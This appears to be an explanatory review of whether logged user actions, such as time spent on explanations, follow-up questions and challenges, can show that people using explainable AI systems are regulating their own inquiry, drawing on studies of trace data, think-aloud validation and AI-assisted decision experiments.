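# Explainable-AI indicators of whether a user is regulating inquiry: what they capture and what they miss

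## Regulating inquiry, and the proposal to measure it through the use of explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a given output, usually to make the system easier to understand and correct. Some researchers have also proposed logging what users do after a system displays an explanation, which might help to tell whether they are thinking the matter through or simply taking the answer.

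Such a log can fail to show whether a user checked the explanation. Suppose Maya and Tom each ask a chatbot whether to drive or take the train to a wedding. The chatbot recommends the train in a four-sentence explanation that gives a distance, a fuel price and a return fare. Maya redoes the sum, notices that the chatbot counted the drive in only one direction, finds that the train is cheaper by even more than it said, and accepts the recommendation. Tom reads the opening words, starts thinking about what to wear, and accepts it too. The log entries are the same for both users: the explanation was on screen for 40 seconds and the recommendation was accepted.

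Traces are recorded user actions or their timing, such as clicks, pauses, messages and edits. A researcher turns traces into an indicator by computing a quantity from them, for example the average number of seconds per explanation, and interpreting it as a sign of what went on in the user's mind.

The word "explanation" covers anything an AI system shows to account for its output, from highlighted data to a written chain of reasoning. But Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measures for explainable AI* that explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, because what counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to find out. By that standard, the chatbot's four sentences explained something to Maya but nothing to Tom, though the software showed them the same text.

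### Inquiry, monitoring and control

Inquiry is the activity of raising a question, gathering and weighing evidence, and settling or revising a belief. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the classic account of it in his 1877 essay "The Fixation of Belief", which describes inquiry as a struggle to get from doubt to belief. The discomfort of doubt starts the struggle, and the inquiry ends when the doubt is gone. The doubt has to be real, so writing down a question doesn't start an inquiry if the writer is not actually unsure. Peirce also noticed that people have several ways of ending doubt. They can cling to the opinion they already hold, adopt whatever an authority tells them, or settle on what seems agreeable to reason. Tom, if in any doubt at all, relied on authority. Peirce preferred the method of science, which tests a belief against something that does not depend on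 anyone's opinion.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich explains how people come to doubt an answer they already have by dividing thinking into three levels. The autonomous mind produces fast, automatic responses. The algorithmic mind has the computing power to hold a response back and work through alternatives. The reflective mind, which contains a person's goals and habits of thought, determines whether the first response should be held back. This helps to explain why clever people make careless mistakes. Tom may be able to check the chatbot's arithmetic but not do it, because nothing at the reflective level prompted him to.

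Research on self-regulated learning divides this reflective work into monitoring, which is keeping track of one's own understanding and progress, and control, which is changing what one does in response. Maya monitored when she noticed the missing return journey, and she exercised control when she redid the sum. Regulating inquiry means doing both, by deciding what to check, how thoroughly to check it, and when to stop. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction in a theory of how people work with generative AI. Kuhn and colleagues worry more that people using AI will not start regulating than that they will regulate badly. Someone who types a question and receives a complete answer has no obvious occasion to plan an approach or test their own understanding.

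A more detailed list of what regulation involves appears in the work of Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, who take it from the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder. Good inquiry, on this list, requires a person to:

- pose a good question
- choose a strategy for answering it
- recognise when they have the answer
- assess the quality of the evidence
- judge whether they have considered all or most of the relevant lines of investigation

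Two items on the list, recognising an answer and judging coverage, involve knowing when to stop. Any measure that relies on how people treat explanations will usually miss the start of an inquiry, because the user has already posed the question and chosen a strategy, including whether to ask an AI system at all, before an explanation appears.

### Why effort is a poor stand-in for regulation

Suppose that a third guest, Irene, took the same train last month and drove the same route the month before. She glances at the chatbot's totals for five seconds, sees that the train figure matches what she paid and that driving cost her more, and accepts the claim. Her record shows less activity than Tom's, yet she compared the claim with good evidence and stopped because she had enough. Another guest might do much more work but regulate it poorly, spending twenty minutes establishing the fuel price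 to the penny when the train costs half as much as the drive.

Epistemic engagement is mental work on whether and why a claim is true. Regulating it means fitting the amount of work to the need, which varies with the person and the purpose. Clark and colleagues point out that people sometimes want a deep understanding of an issue and sometimes only a passing familiarity. Their formal model of a user's preferences includes a number for how the user trades error against ignorance, ranging from 0 (wants above all to avoid false information) to 1 (wants the widest coverage). Two people with different settings have good reason to check the same explanation differently, but time spent and clicks do not reveal a user's setting.

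Kuhn and colleagues make a similar point about stopping. People often go back and forth with generative AI until the output seems good enough or they judge that they have understood enough, and setting that threshold is part of regulation. They also distinguish two kinds of delegation that look alike in a log. Outsourcing is delegating routine work that has little to do with what the person is trying to learn, such as formatting. Cognitive offloading, in their narrower use of the term, is delegating the reasoning that would have produced the learning. A student who accepts the AI's output without reading the explanation has probably regulated well if the output is a reformatted bibliography, but not if it is a proof and the student has an exam on proofs the next day.

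There is some evidence that how people use an AI assistant affects how well they later work without it. Kuhn and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which participants worked with an assistant and then lost access to it. Of the participants given access, 61% had used the assistant mainly to obtain solutions, and they did worse without it than they had on a pretest. The 27% who had used it for hints and clarification did better than on their pretest. Because the groups scored alike at the start, Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the difference arose from how people used the tool and not from who they were. That is plausible, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups may have differed in motivation despite their similar scores.

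### The proposal by Woodruff and Hewitt

Earl Woodruff and Jim Hewitt (2026), of the University of Toronto, draw on both Peirce and Stanovich in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, a perspective article published in March. They analyse what happens when people pursue knowledge with a language model, and propose measuring "epistemic agency" by combining three sources of evidence: explainable AI, discourse analysis (the study of what users say) and measures of rational thinking.

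Simion's *On Exercising Epistemic Agency* describes a dispute among philosophers over whether epistemic agency exists. Sceptics argue that because nobody can form a belief at will, people don't exercise agency in believing. Optimists reply that agency requires only the capacity to act for reasons, so epistemic agency is easy to have. A measurement project can set much of this dispute aside, because people can choose some of what they do when they inquire. Tom cannot simply decide to believe that the train is cheaper, but he can decide to redo the sum. Kuhn and colleagues define epistemic agency in a way that suits this purpose, as the capacity to start, monitor, validate and coordinate the processes by which one comes to know things, and to take responsibility for them. Regulating inquiry is the part of this capacity that a person exercises during the inquiry.

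Woodruff and Hewitt argue that the user should supply the regulation because the outputs of language models do not qualify as knowledge. The outputs lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. The idea of commitment has roots in the work of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, for whom to know something is to have a place in the "space of reasons", where one can justify a claim and others can hold one to it. In Stanovich's terms, Woodruff and Hewitt credit the models with strong autonomous and algorithmic abilities, such as recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, but reserve reflective control for humans. They therefore recommend a division of labour in which the AI system acts as a "Knowledge-Building Partner", supporting inquiry without claiming authority over what is true.

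The claim about machines is the part of this argument most open to challenge. Current reasoning models check their intermediate steps and abandon lines of thought that fail, which looks much like monitoring and control. Anyone who denies that this is reflective control needs a reason that does not rest on behaviour alone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) starts from the opposite description, treating AI systems as epistemic agents in their own right, and discusses how developers can make them trustworthy and align them with human goals for knowledge. It also raises the concern that evaluating complex AI reasoning can overburden users and so undermine the critical engagement it was meant to encourage.

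Kuhn and colleagues defend the same division of labour on the grounds that somebody has to be answerable for whether a claim is warranted, and an AI system cannot be. Even a perfectly reliable system would therefore leave evaluative authority with the human. This argument is better at establishing who is answerable for a claim than how much that person must check. An accountant, for example, is answerable for the accounts without re-adding every column that the spreadsheet has already added.

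A third reason concerns what users can do once the AI system is gone. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) adopt the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that responsible judgment requires people to be the source of their own judgments. On this view, a system that gives users a verified conclusion has replaced them as that source. They argue that an explanation does not change this, because it comes with the conclusion, and the user reasons from that conclusion.

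They tested the practical side of this with 961 participants who had to judge whether claims were true. One group received an AI-written verdict with supporting evidence. Another explored evidence with the AI system, which withheld the verdict. A third read unrelated news, and a fourth searched for evidence without AI. Both AI groups made the largest immediate gains in accuracy, about one standard deviation more than the news readers. Ten days later, working without the system on new claims, they did no better than the news readers, while the people who had searched for themselves kept a large advantage. The researchers added the self-search group in a later phase and did not randomise it alongside the other three, which weakens that comparison. The exploring group's result still makes it harder to infer learning from activity, because the system had given these participants evidence to work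 through and invited provisional judgments along the way.

The case for measuring users holds even if reflective control is not uniquely human. However well a language model regulates its own reasoning, the user may not regulate theirs, and this matters whenever somebody relies on the user to notice a mistake or expects them to learn.

### What researchers log

Researchers were recording how people use explanations well before this proposal. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles reporting 121 user studies, from a literature search that ended in February 2024. They counted 126 measurements of explainability. Of these, 113 were based mostly on what participants reported, such as ratings of how satisfying or understandable an explanation was. The other 13, about a tenth, recorded behaviour.

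| Logged behaviour | Measurements | How researchers recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5 | Clicks on an explanation icon; how often users tapped a button |
| Time | 4 | Time on pop-up notes; time looking at the explanation, from an eye tracker |
| Access | 3 | Whether users opened or skipped the explanation; which types they opened |
| Initiation | 1 | Hints received before the user first opened an explanation; openings per hint |

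The label "initiation", which comes from Conati and colleagues' study of a tutoring system, can mislead. It describes how readily learners opened explanations after receiving hints, not whether the learner or the system began the exchange. The same study also contributed measures of time and access, so the table rests on even less evidence than 13 measurements suggest.

Zhang and colleagues think that time logs can give insight into engagement and cognitive effort, but they criticize how researchers have used such measures. They write that engagement with an explanation often doesn't match the results of that engagement, and that previous research has largely ignored this problem. They point to a widely used category, "human-AI performance", which combines measures of how people interact with explanations and measures of whether seeing an explanation improves their answers. The category can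 include clicks, accuracy and the rate at which users accept advice. A rise in clicks could mean that users were curious or that the explanation was hard to follow. The acceptance rate, which Zhang and colleagues class with the results, is also ambiguous because it rises whether users accept good advice or bad advice.

Follow-up questions and objections do not appear among the logged behaviours. The interfaces probably account for much of this. Of the 86 explanation set-ups that Zhang and colleagues could analyse, 42 were static, such as screenshots and prepared text, so participants could not question them. Only four of the interactive ones were chatbots. The closest measure in the survey is "scrutability", whether an explanation lets users judge and correct the system, which was measured three times. Researchers assessed it by asking participants how far they agreed with statements. The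 answers showed whether people felt able to find the system wrong, but not whether they tried to.

Chat interfaces record far more. Kuhn and colleagues list sequences of prompts, patterns of revision and response times among the data that could show how work shifts between person and machine, and they propose several warning signs. One is that a user consistently consults the AI before expressing any idea of their own. Another, which they call reflection compression, is moving rapidly from the AI's output to finishing the task without evaluating that output. They specify that the term means the absence of a genuine pause, not merely a short one. That distinction is right, but a log records only how long the pause lasted. To detect a third sign, a mismatch between confidence and performance, they would interrupt the work with brief questions that users must answer without AI, which requires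 data beyond the ordinary log. They present all of this as untested theory.

Anyone who runs a chat system that explains its answers can easily measure three indicators. The simplest is the time a user spends on an explanation, which assumes that checking takes time. The second is follow-up questions, which seem to come closer to inquiry because people inquire largely by asking, although Peirce's warning about questions asked without real doubt applies to all of them. The third is challenges, where the user objects to the explanation or rejects the advice that came with it. A challenge looks like evidence of the reflective mind, but a stubborn user can just as easily challenge the AI system when it is right.

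## How a logged action becomes evidence about thinking

Researchers use the same process to infer a user's thinking from any of these indicators. The software records events. Researchers then clean the log, compute features such as the number of seconds between two events, and combine the features into a score for a session or a person. Finally, they use the score to infer what that person was thinking. Each step rests on an assumption, and early mistakes carry through to the final inference. Researchers on self-regulated learning used this process long before chatbots, so much of the evidence on how well it works comes from online courses and essay-writing software.

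### From event to score

The software stored the times when the explanation appeared and when Tom accepted the recommendation, and somebody subtracted one from the other to get his 40 seconds. *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?* (Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues, 2015) describes the same practice in Moodle, a platform that universities use to run courses. Moodle stores when a student opens a page but not how long the student stays there, so researchers estimate the duration from the gap before the next record. It logs a forum post only when the student submits it, so researchers can't separate the time spent writing a reply from the time spent reading the discussion beforehand.

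Using the gap assumes that the student spent all of it on the recorded activity. This assumption is wrong whenever someone leaves a tab open and does something else. Kovanović and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Calderwood and colleagues (2014), who observed 58 students with cameras and an eye tracker during three hours of study. The students were distracted 35 times on average, for a total of 25 minutes. The log can also miss time spent studying, such as when a student turns from the screen to a printed article.

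*Construct and consequential validity for learning analytics based on trace data* points out that even "raw" data are biased by the theory used to decide what to collect. If developers believe that checking means opening sources, they will log clicks on source links and have no record of Irene checking the chatbot's figures from memory.

Researchers cleaning a log must decide how to treat implausibly long gaps between actions. They often cap them at 10, 30 or 60 minutes, assuming that a longer gap means the user was away rather than thinking. One study of tutoring software put the best cut-off at 80 seconds. Any such threshold will misclassify some people, such as a slow reader who spends twelve minutes reading a page.

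Kovanović and colleagues tested how much this decision matters. They took the logs of 81 students in an online master's course in software engineering, estimated time in 15 different ways, and used the time spent on five activities to predict final grades. Depending on the estimation method, time explained between 6% and 28% of the variation in grades. The coefficient for time spent on course resources, which measures its relationship with grades when the other activities are held constant, ranged from −0.43 to 0.13. The positive values were not statistically significant, so depending on the method, a researcher would have reported either that students who spent longer on the resources got lower grades or that there was no relationship. The method that explained the most variation replaced every gap of more than ten minutes with the student's own average for that activity. It isn't necessarily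 the most accurate, because with 81 students and 15 methods, some will fit well by luck. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming* suggests that differences of this kind may partly explain why studies contradict one another.

Researchers write rules that assign psychological meanings to the cleaned events. *Discovering Self-Regulated Learning Patterns in Chatbot-Powered Education Environment* (2025) gives the example of a learner who drags a resource into a goal list, which a researcher may code as goal setting. A set of these rules is called a process library. The method is still current, and *Self-Regulated Learning in Essay Writing* (2026) describes its use with clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes. Applying these rules means assuming that a given pattern of actions has one meaning.

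The same logged actions can reflect different kinds of thinking. In the 45-minute sessions that Fan, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards investigating the validity of measurement of self-regulated learning*, some students read the instructions and then opened a planning tool, which could mean that they were making a plan or checking their progress against one. After discussion, the researchers decided to count the sequence as planning in the first 15 minutes and as monitoring after that. They kept this rule in their final library, although when they compared it with what the students were saying at the time, 62% of what they had counted as planning coincided with talk about getting to know the task and only 20% with talk about planning.

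A score also assumes that the same number means the same thing for different people. Five seconds was enough for Irene, but a guest who had never taken the train or driven the route could not have checked anything in that time. Comparing one person's scores across tasks is also difficult. Researchers usually test a psychological measure by seeing whether it gives a similar result when repeated, but *Construct and consequential validity* warns that self-regulating learners complicate this test because they act as agents. Someone who fits their effort to the need should score high on one task and low on the next, so a very stable score might be a sign of habit.

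### How much a sign is worth

Even a perfectly measured score supports a claim about regulation only if it appears more often when people regulate than when they don't. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more often:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, given regulation) ÷ P(sign, given no regulation)

A ratio of 1 means that the sign is worthless as evidence, however impressive it looks. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of seeing the sign. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

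odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, users regulate their inquiry in 30% of sessions. A sign such as a follow-up question appears in 80% of those sessions and in 50% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The odds of regulation before seeing the sign are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of about 0.69, which is a probability of about 41%.

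Counting sessions gives the same answer. Of 1,000 sessions, 300 are regulated, and 240 of these show the sign. Of the other 700, 350 also show it. So 590 sessions show the sign, and only 240 of them, or 41%, are regulated. This figure is easy to confuse with the 80% of regulated sessions that show the sign. To raise the probability that a session is regulated from 30% to 80%, a sign would need a likelihood ratio of more than 9.

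In this example, the absence of the sign is more informative than its presence. Of the 410 sessions without it, 60 are regulated, so the probability that a session is regulated falls from 30% to about 15%. A researcher could reasonably use such an indicator to find groups of sessions to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for telling a particular student that they had thought for themselves.

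### What to test an indicator against

To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers have to know which sessions were regulated. They can't learn that from the indicator itself, so they need an independent outcome to compare it with. The outcomes they usually use are evidence of different things.

| Yardstick | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, tested soon afterwards | The user took something in from the explanation | Whether they asked if it was true, and whether they will remember it |
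| Seeded errors caught | The user noticed a mistake | Whether they check as closely outside an experiment |
| Later performance without AI | The user kept a skill or some knowledge | Which part of the earlier session produced it |
| Think-aloud reports | What the user had in mind at that moment | Thoughts they did not voice, and whether talking changed their thinking |

Researchers have long used tests of learning to check their interpretations of logged actions. Fan and colleagues describe how Aleven and colleagues (2006) modelled the way students seek help from tutoring software and checked the model against how much the students learned. The timing of the test can change the result. In the *Althea* experiment, the gains from working with AI were large at first but had disappeared ten days later.

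Seeded errors give the most direct evidence of whether a user checked a claim, and experimenters have used them in tasks such as judging advice and reviewing code. Experimenters also need to count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. User satisfaction can't replace these measures. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with explanations that were either informative ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn") or empty ("This move is the most advantageous"). They argue from their results that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality.

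None of the measures directly shows whether people matched their effort to what was needed. A learning test would classify Irene as disengaged because she learned nothing new from the chatbot's explanation.

### Traces compared with thinking aloud

Thinking aloud is the standard for checking log data that comes closest to observing regulation as it happens. Participants say what they are thinking while they work, and trained coders classify what they say. Fan and colleagues used it to test a whole process library with 44 students at a Dutch university. The students had 45 minutes to read about artificial intelligence and two teaching topics and write a 300- to 400-word essay about learning in school in 2035. The software logged their keystrokes, clicks and scrolling while a microphone recorded their speech.

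The researchers first wrote their rules from theory. They then took all the time when the traces and the talk each indicated some process, and calculated the share in which both indicated the same one. This match rate had a median of 39% for the 32 students whose data they used to develop the rules, and it rose to 54% after they revised the rules to agree better with the talk. The revised rules reached 55% for the 12 students whose data they had set aside, so the improvement didn't come merely from fitting the rules to particular students. A second round of revision brought little further improvement.

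Most of the mistakes in the first set of rules made students' thinking look better than it was. The traces indicated that students spent half of the session elaborating and organising ideas, but their talk indicated that they did so for about a quarter of the time that the coders could classify. Much of the disagreement came from highlighting. The rules counted it as organising, but the recordings suggested that most students who highlighted were simply reading and marking words as they went. Another rule counted writing after a look at the instructions as monitoring, when students were usually just continuing the essay. A rule that counts opening an explanation and scrolling through it as evaluation could easily make the same kind of mistake.

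Some of the mismatches behind the 55% match rate may come from the think-aloud data rather than from errors in the traces. The coders had nothing to classify for 42% of the session, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Students also clicked on the timer without mentioning it. Nearly 80% of these clicks coincided with talk that the coders classed as reading or elaborating, yet the researchers still counted them as monitoring because checking the time is hard to interpret in any other way. That is sensible for a timer, but it means that the researchers put theory ahead of the think-aloud data in some cases, so the final library is not a pure test of the traces against the talk.

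*Self-regulated Learning Processes in Secondary Education* (2024) argues that traces are more objective than self-reports because they require no reporting, while what people say may be incomplete or influenced by knowing that someone is observing them. Traces are more objective about what the student clicked, but inferring a mental process from those clicks still depends on a rule that someone devised.

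Fan, Rakovic and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a fuller picture*, also compared the two kinds of data from 44 students, this time by dividing the session into segments. The two methods were interchangeable in only 17% of segments. In another 27% they pointed to different processes, and in about 45% only one of them detected a process at all. Where both detected a process, they agreed about 39% of the time. The researchers conclude that the methods complement each other, which is fair, but it also means that a log alone is incomplete evidence. Jansen, van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *A mixed method approach to studying self-regulated learning in MOOCs*, added interviews to the traces from online courses because traces lack information on how and why learners behave as they do.

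These studies do not supply a likelihood ratio, which requires knowing how often the traces indicate a process when it is absent. Fan and colleagues report a "specificity" of about 22% for the first set of rules, but they define it as the share of trace-detected processes that the think-aloud data confirmed, which statisticians usually call precision. Developers have begun to build on the method. *The FLoRA Engine* (2024) presents the same comparison with think-aloud data, including the match rate, as part of a system for measuring and supporting learners' regulation.

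### Learning as the yardstick: the meal experiments

Think-aloud studies are laborious, and talking may disturb the task. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, instead measured learning, and their study has become a model for this approach. They reasoned that people learn from an explanation only if they process it thoughtfully, so learning should show whether they did.

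Their participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question tested one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts. The first was a pre-test, the second came with some form of help, and the third was a post-test without help. Every participant received three forms of help, each on different facts. One was minimal feedback, in which they learned only whether their answer was correct. In another, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering. The third was help from a simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant, and the form of this help varied between experiments. The Meal Assistant was always right, although participants were told that it was right most of the time.

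Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as normalized change, the fraction of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

c = (later score − pre-test score) ÷ (1 − pre-test score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5, which is the 25-point gain divided by the 50 points still available. If the percentage correct falls, the change is divided by the pre-test percentage instead. The change from the pre-test to the assisted question measures the immediate benefit, and the change from the pre-test to the post-test measures learning.

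| Help from the AI system | Participants | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning from minimal feedback | Learning from feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the user's own first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs helped people choose better at the time. But when people received a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than from being told "Correct" or "Not quite". Committing to their own answer first made no difference, although Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to help them learn more. People did learn when the Meal Assistant gave only the explanation and left them to work out which meal it favoured. The result held in a replication with 300 people, though the paper's table of participants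 lists 270.

The second experiment raises a problem for anyone who relies on traces. Its log would show users answering for themselves, receiving an explanation, and then improving their answers. That looks like inquiry, yet these users retained no more than those who received almost no help.

The study has limits, several of which Gajos and Mamykina point out. The decisions had no consequences, the post-test came within minutes, and the assistant was always right, so participants had no errors to catch. In the explanation-only design, green arrows drew attention to the explanation, while in the other two AI designs they pointed to the recommended answer. No single experiment compared all three AI designs, and participants were mostly paid workers in the first explanation-only experiment but mostly volunteers in the other two. The replication makes this difference less of a concern, because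 it used only volunteers and got the same result.

### From "no learning" to "no engagement"

Gajos and Mamykina inferred engagement from learning rather than measuring it directly, and they present the inference as a hypothesis. People who answer new questions correctly because of an explanation must have processed it. A lack of learning is weaker evidence that they didn't, because it has several possible causes.

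One is that the explanation lacked what the person needed. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that people may attend to an explanation and still not learn, because it justifies the AI's choice without addressing their mistake. They tested this with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. Some received an ordinary explanation that listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Others received one that compared the AI's choice with the answer a person would probably have given, and covered only the points where the two differed. The second group improved significantly more at making such decisions unaided.

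This shows that content affects learning, but not whether the people who learned less had been paying attention. Buçinca and colleagues expected the comparisons to increase engagement as well as fill gaps in knowledge. The objection is also weaker against the meal experiments. People chose between only two meals, so every explanation was already a comparison, and the sentences were informative enough that people learned a good deal from them when they received them as feedback. Something about receiving the same sentences alongside a recommendation stopped people from learning, and shallow processing is a plausible cause. Gajos and Mamykina mention other possible causes, including that people may take feedback on their own answer more seriously than optional advice from a machine.

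Alternatively, people may have thought about the explanation only as much as the immediate decision required. Maya checked the chatbot's sum carefully, but she would probably show no improvement on a test of the prices of other journeys. If a participant in a six-minute quiz with a reliable assistant decides that facts about avocados aren't worth remembering, they may be regulating their effort quite well.

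People can also evidently study an explanation closely enough to learn from it without checking whether it is true. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports two experiments with an assistant that was wrong on more than a quarter of questions. In the first, with 316 participants, how much people learned had practically no correlation with how often they went wrong when the assistant was wrong (r = 0.008). If both reflected the same engagement, people who learned more should have been misled less often. The measures were rough, with only six questions in the final test, and this could have hidden a correlation. But explanations without recommendations, the design that had produced learning in the meal experiments, also led to more overreliance than the other forms of help.

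The second experiment tested this prediction on 964 people. Overall, learning did not differ significantly across the six forms of assistance. Compared with recommendations plus explanations, explanations alone increased both learning and overreliance, but only among people with a low need for cognition, who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiments, people with a high need for cognition had learned more from explanations alone. The benefit of withholding the recommendation is therefore less certain than the meal experiments alone suggest, at least when the assistant makes mistakes.

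## Time spent on an explanation

Time is the easiest of the three indicators to collect, because software can record it without interrupting anyone, but researchers disagree about whether a long time is a good sign. It is for those looking for epistemic engagement. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring how long people need to answer a question, but they treat this time as a sign of the mental load that an explanation imposes, and they want developers to produce explanations that people can interpret easily. They also warn that the measure is very noisy and does not necessarily correlate with how well an explanation works.

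### Page timers, decision times and eye tracking

A page timer runs from when a page appears until the user submits an answer or leaves, so it counts everything the user does in between. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports page times, including the time spent entering ratings, from a study in which people rated charts about AI predictions with or without an added explanation from a language model. Among 128 participants, the explanations raised the median time only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. The extra time is enough to read only a few words, so people either skimmed the explanation or spent less time on something else, such as the chart. The page times don't show which. In a second sample of 63 people, the explanations increased the median time by 80% to 158%, depending on the scenario.

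Researchers can narrow the measurement by asking users for their own answer first, then showing the AI's advice and timing only this second stage. This excludes the time spent understanding the problem, but the measured time still combines reading the explanation, comparing it with the data and hesitating before clicking.

An eye tracker comes closer to measuring attention to the explanation itself. It records fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one point, and researchers add up the fixations that fall on the explanation. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) did this in a study of tutoring software that gives students hints, and divided each student's total by the number of hints received. Eye tracking excludes time when students look away from the screen, but it can't exclude time when they look at the text while thinking about something else.

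With any of these methods, researchers have to decide how to handle very long times. In laboratory and online experiments, they usually set much tighter limits than the 10 to 60 minutes common in research on online courses. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, excluded six people who took more than five minutes on a single question, assuming that something had distracted them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, kept everyone but counted any time over 60 seconds as 60, so someone who thought hard for three minutes was recorded as taking the same time as someone who thought for one. Reporting medians is less drastic, because a few very long times barely change a median.

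Even without such interruptions, times are lopsided. Nobody can take less than zero seconds, but some people take several minutes. In a study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the mean time for a final decision was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9. Researchers deal with this by analysing the logarithm of the time, which makes equal ratios count as equal steps. Going from 2 to 4 seconds then counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The model adds up effects on the log scale:

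log(time) = baseline + effect of format + effect of agreement + …

Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so each effect becomes a multiplier on the time. An effect of 0.69 doubles the time.

### Quick decisions in the student-dropout study

Spillner and colleagues set out to study trust and assumed that participants would read the explanations. They changed the subject of their paper when the time participants spent on the explanations suggested otherwise.

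The study's 283 online participants each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of data about each student that included grades, credits, family background and debts. The stated purpose was to direct extra support to students who needed it. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. One group of 72 saw only the prediction. The others also saw which data had most influenced the prediction, shown as coloured highlighting in the table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a written text (74). All three formats contained the same information.

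In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice, though that figure appears to include the group who had no explanation to read. As a test, the researchers hid an instruction inside one of the bar-chart and text explanations, telling participants to choose an answer that was wrong and contradicted both the data and the AI's prediction. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

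Spillner and colleagues first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but they came to distrust the test. They had hidden the instruction too well, and they had put it in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so nobody had much reason to read on. Participants also performed about as well as people who had done a similar task in the laboratory. Another problem is that a participant might have read the instruction and reasonably declined to give a wrong answer about a student who needed help. The test is therefore poor evidence that people were careless, though it is good evidence that most of them did not read every explanation in full.

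The researchers then checked whether people who decided quickly made more mistakes.

| Time taken | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2–5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5–20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The first column sorts decisions by how long people took before seeing the advice, and the second by how long they took afterwards. Accuracy was almost the same for quick and slow first choices, but the quickest final choices were the most accurate.

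The quick and slow decisions were about different cases, so comparing them does not show that thinking about the advice did harm. The published rates imply that participants ended up right in roughly 83% of cases where the AI agreed with their first choice, but in only about 55% of cases where it disagreed. They also took about half as long when the AI agreed. Quick decisions therefore included more cases in which the participant and the AI had independently reached the same answer. The table does not adjust for this or for the difficulty of the cases.

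Spillner and colleagues' model of the second decision time shows how much depended on what people were looking at. All the multipliers for format compare it with receiving no explanation:

- written text: 3.98
- bar chart: 3.16
- highlighting: 1.87
- AI agreement with the first choice: 0.54

The model's baseline time is about 4 seconds, with no explanation and an AI that disagrees. A written explanation raises this to about 16 seconds, which falls to about 9 if the AI agrees. Spillner and colleagues attribute much of the difference between formats to length and complexity. Reading text takes longer than seeing colours, even when both convey the same facts.

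People who took longer over their first choice also took longer over the advice. The paper reports a 26% increase for each doubling of time on the first choice, although the coefficient appears to be for natural logarithms, which would make the increase about 18%. Neither experience with AI nor knowledge of the subject had a significant effect. Together these factors explained 47% of the variation in log time. Of the rest, about three times as much came from unexplained differences between one decision and the next as from lasting differences between people. The model's estimates imply that the same person, given the same format and kind of advice, would often take twice or half as long as expected. A single time is therefore weak evidence about a person.

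### Time and changes of mind

We might expect a user who reads an explanation carefully to change their mind more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong, so they could only partly tell the difference.

The formats that took longest were also the most persuasive. Compared with no explanation, a written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and a bar chart by 4.9. If a third of people would have switched without an explanation, about three quarters would switch with a written one. These estimates are very imprecise, and the one for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. Highlighting had no clear effect.

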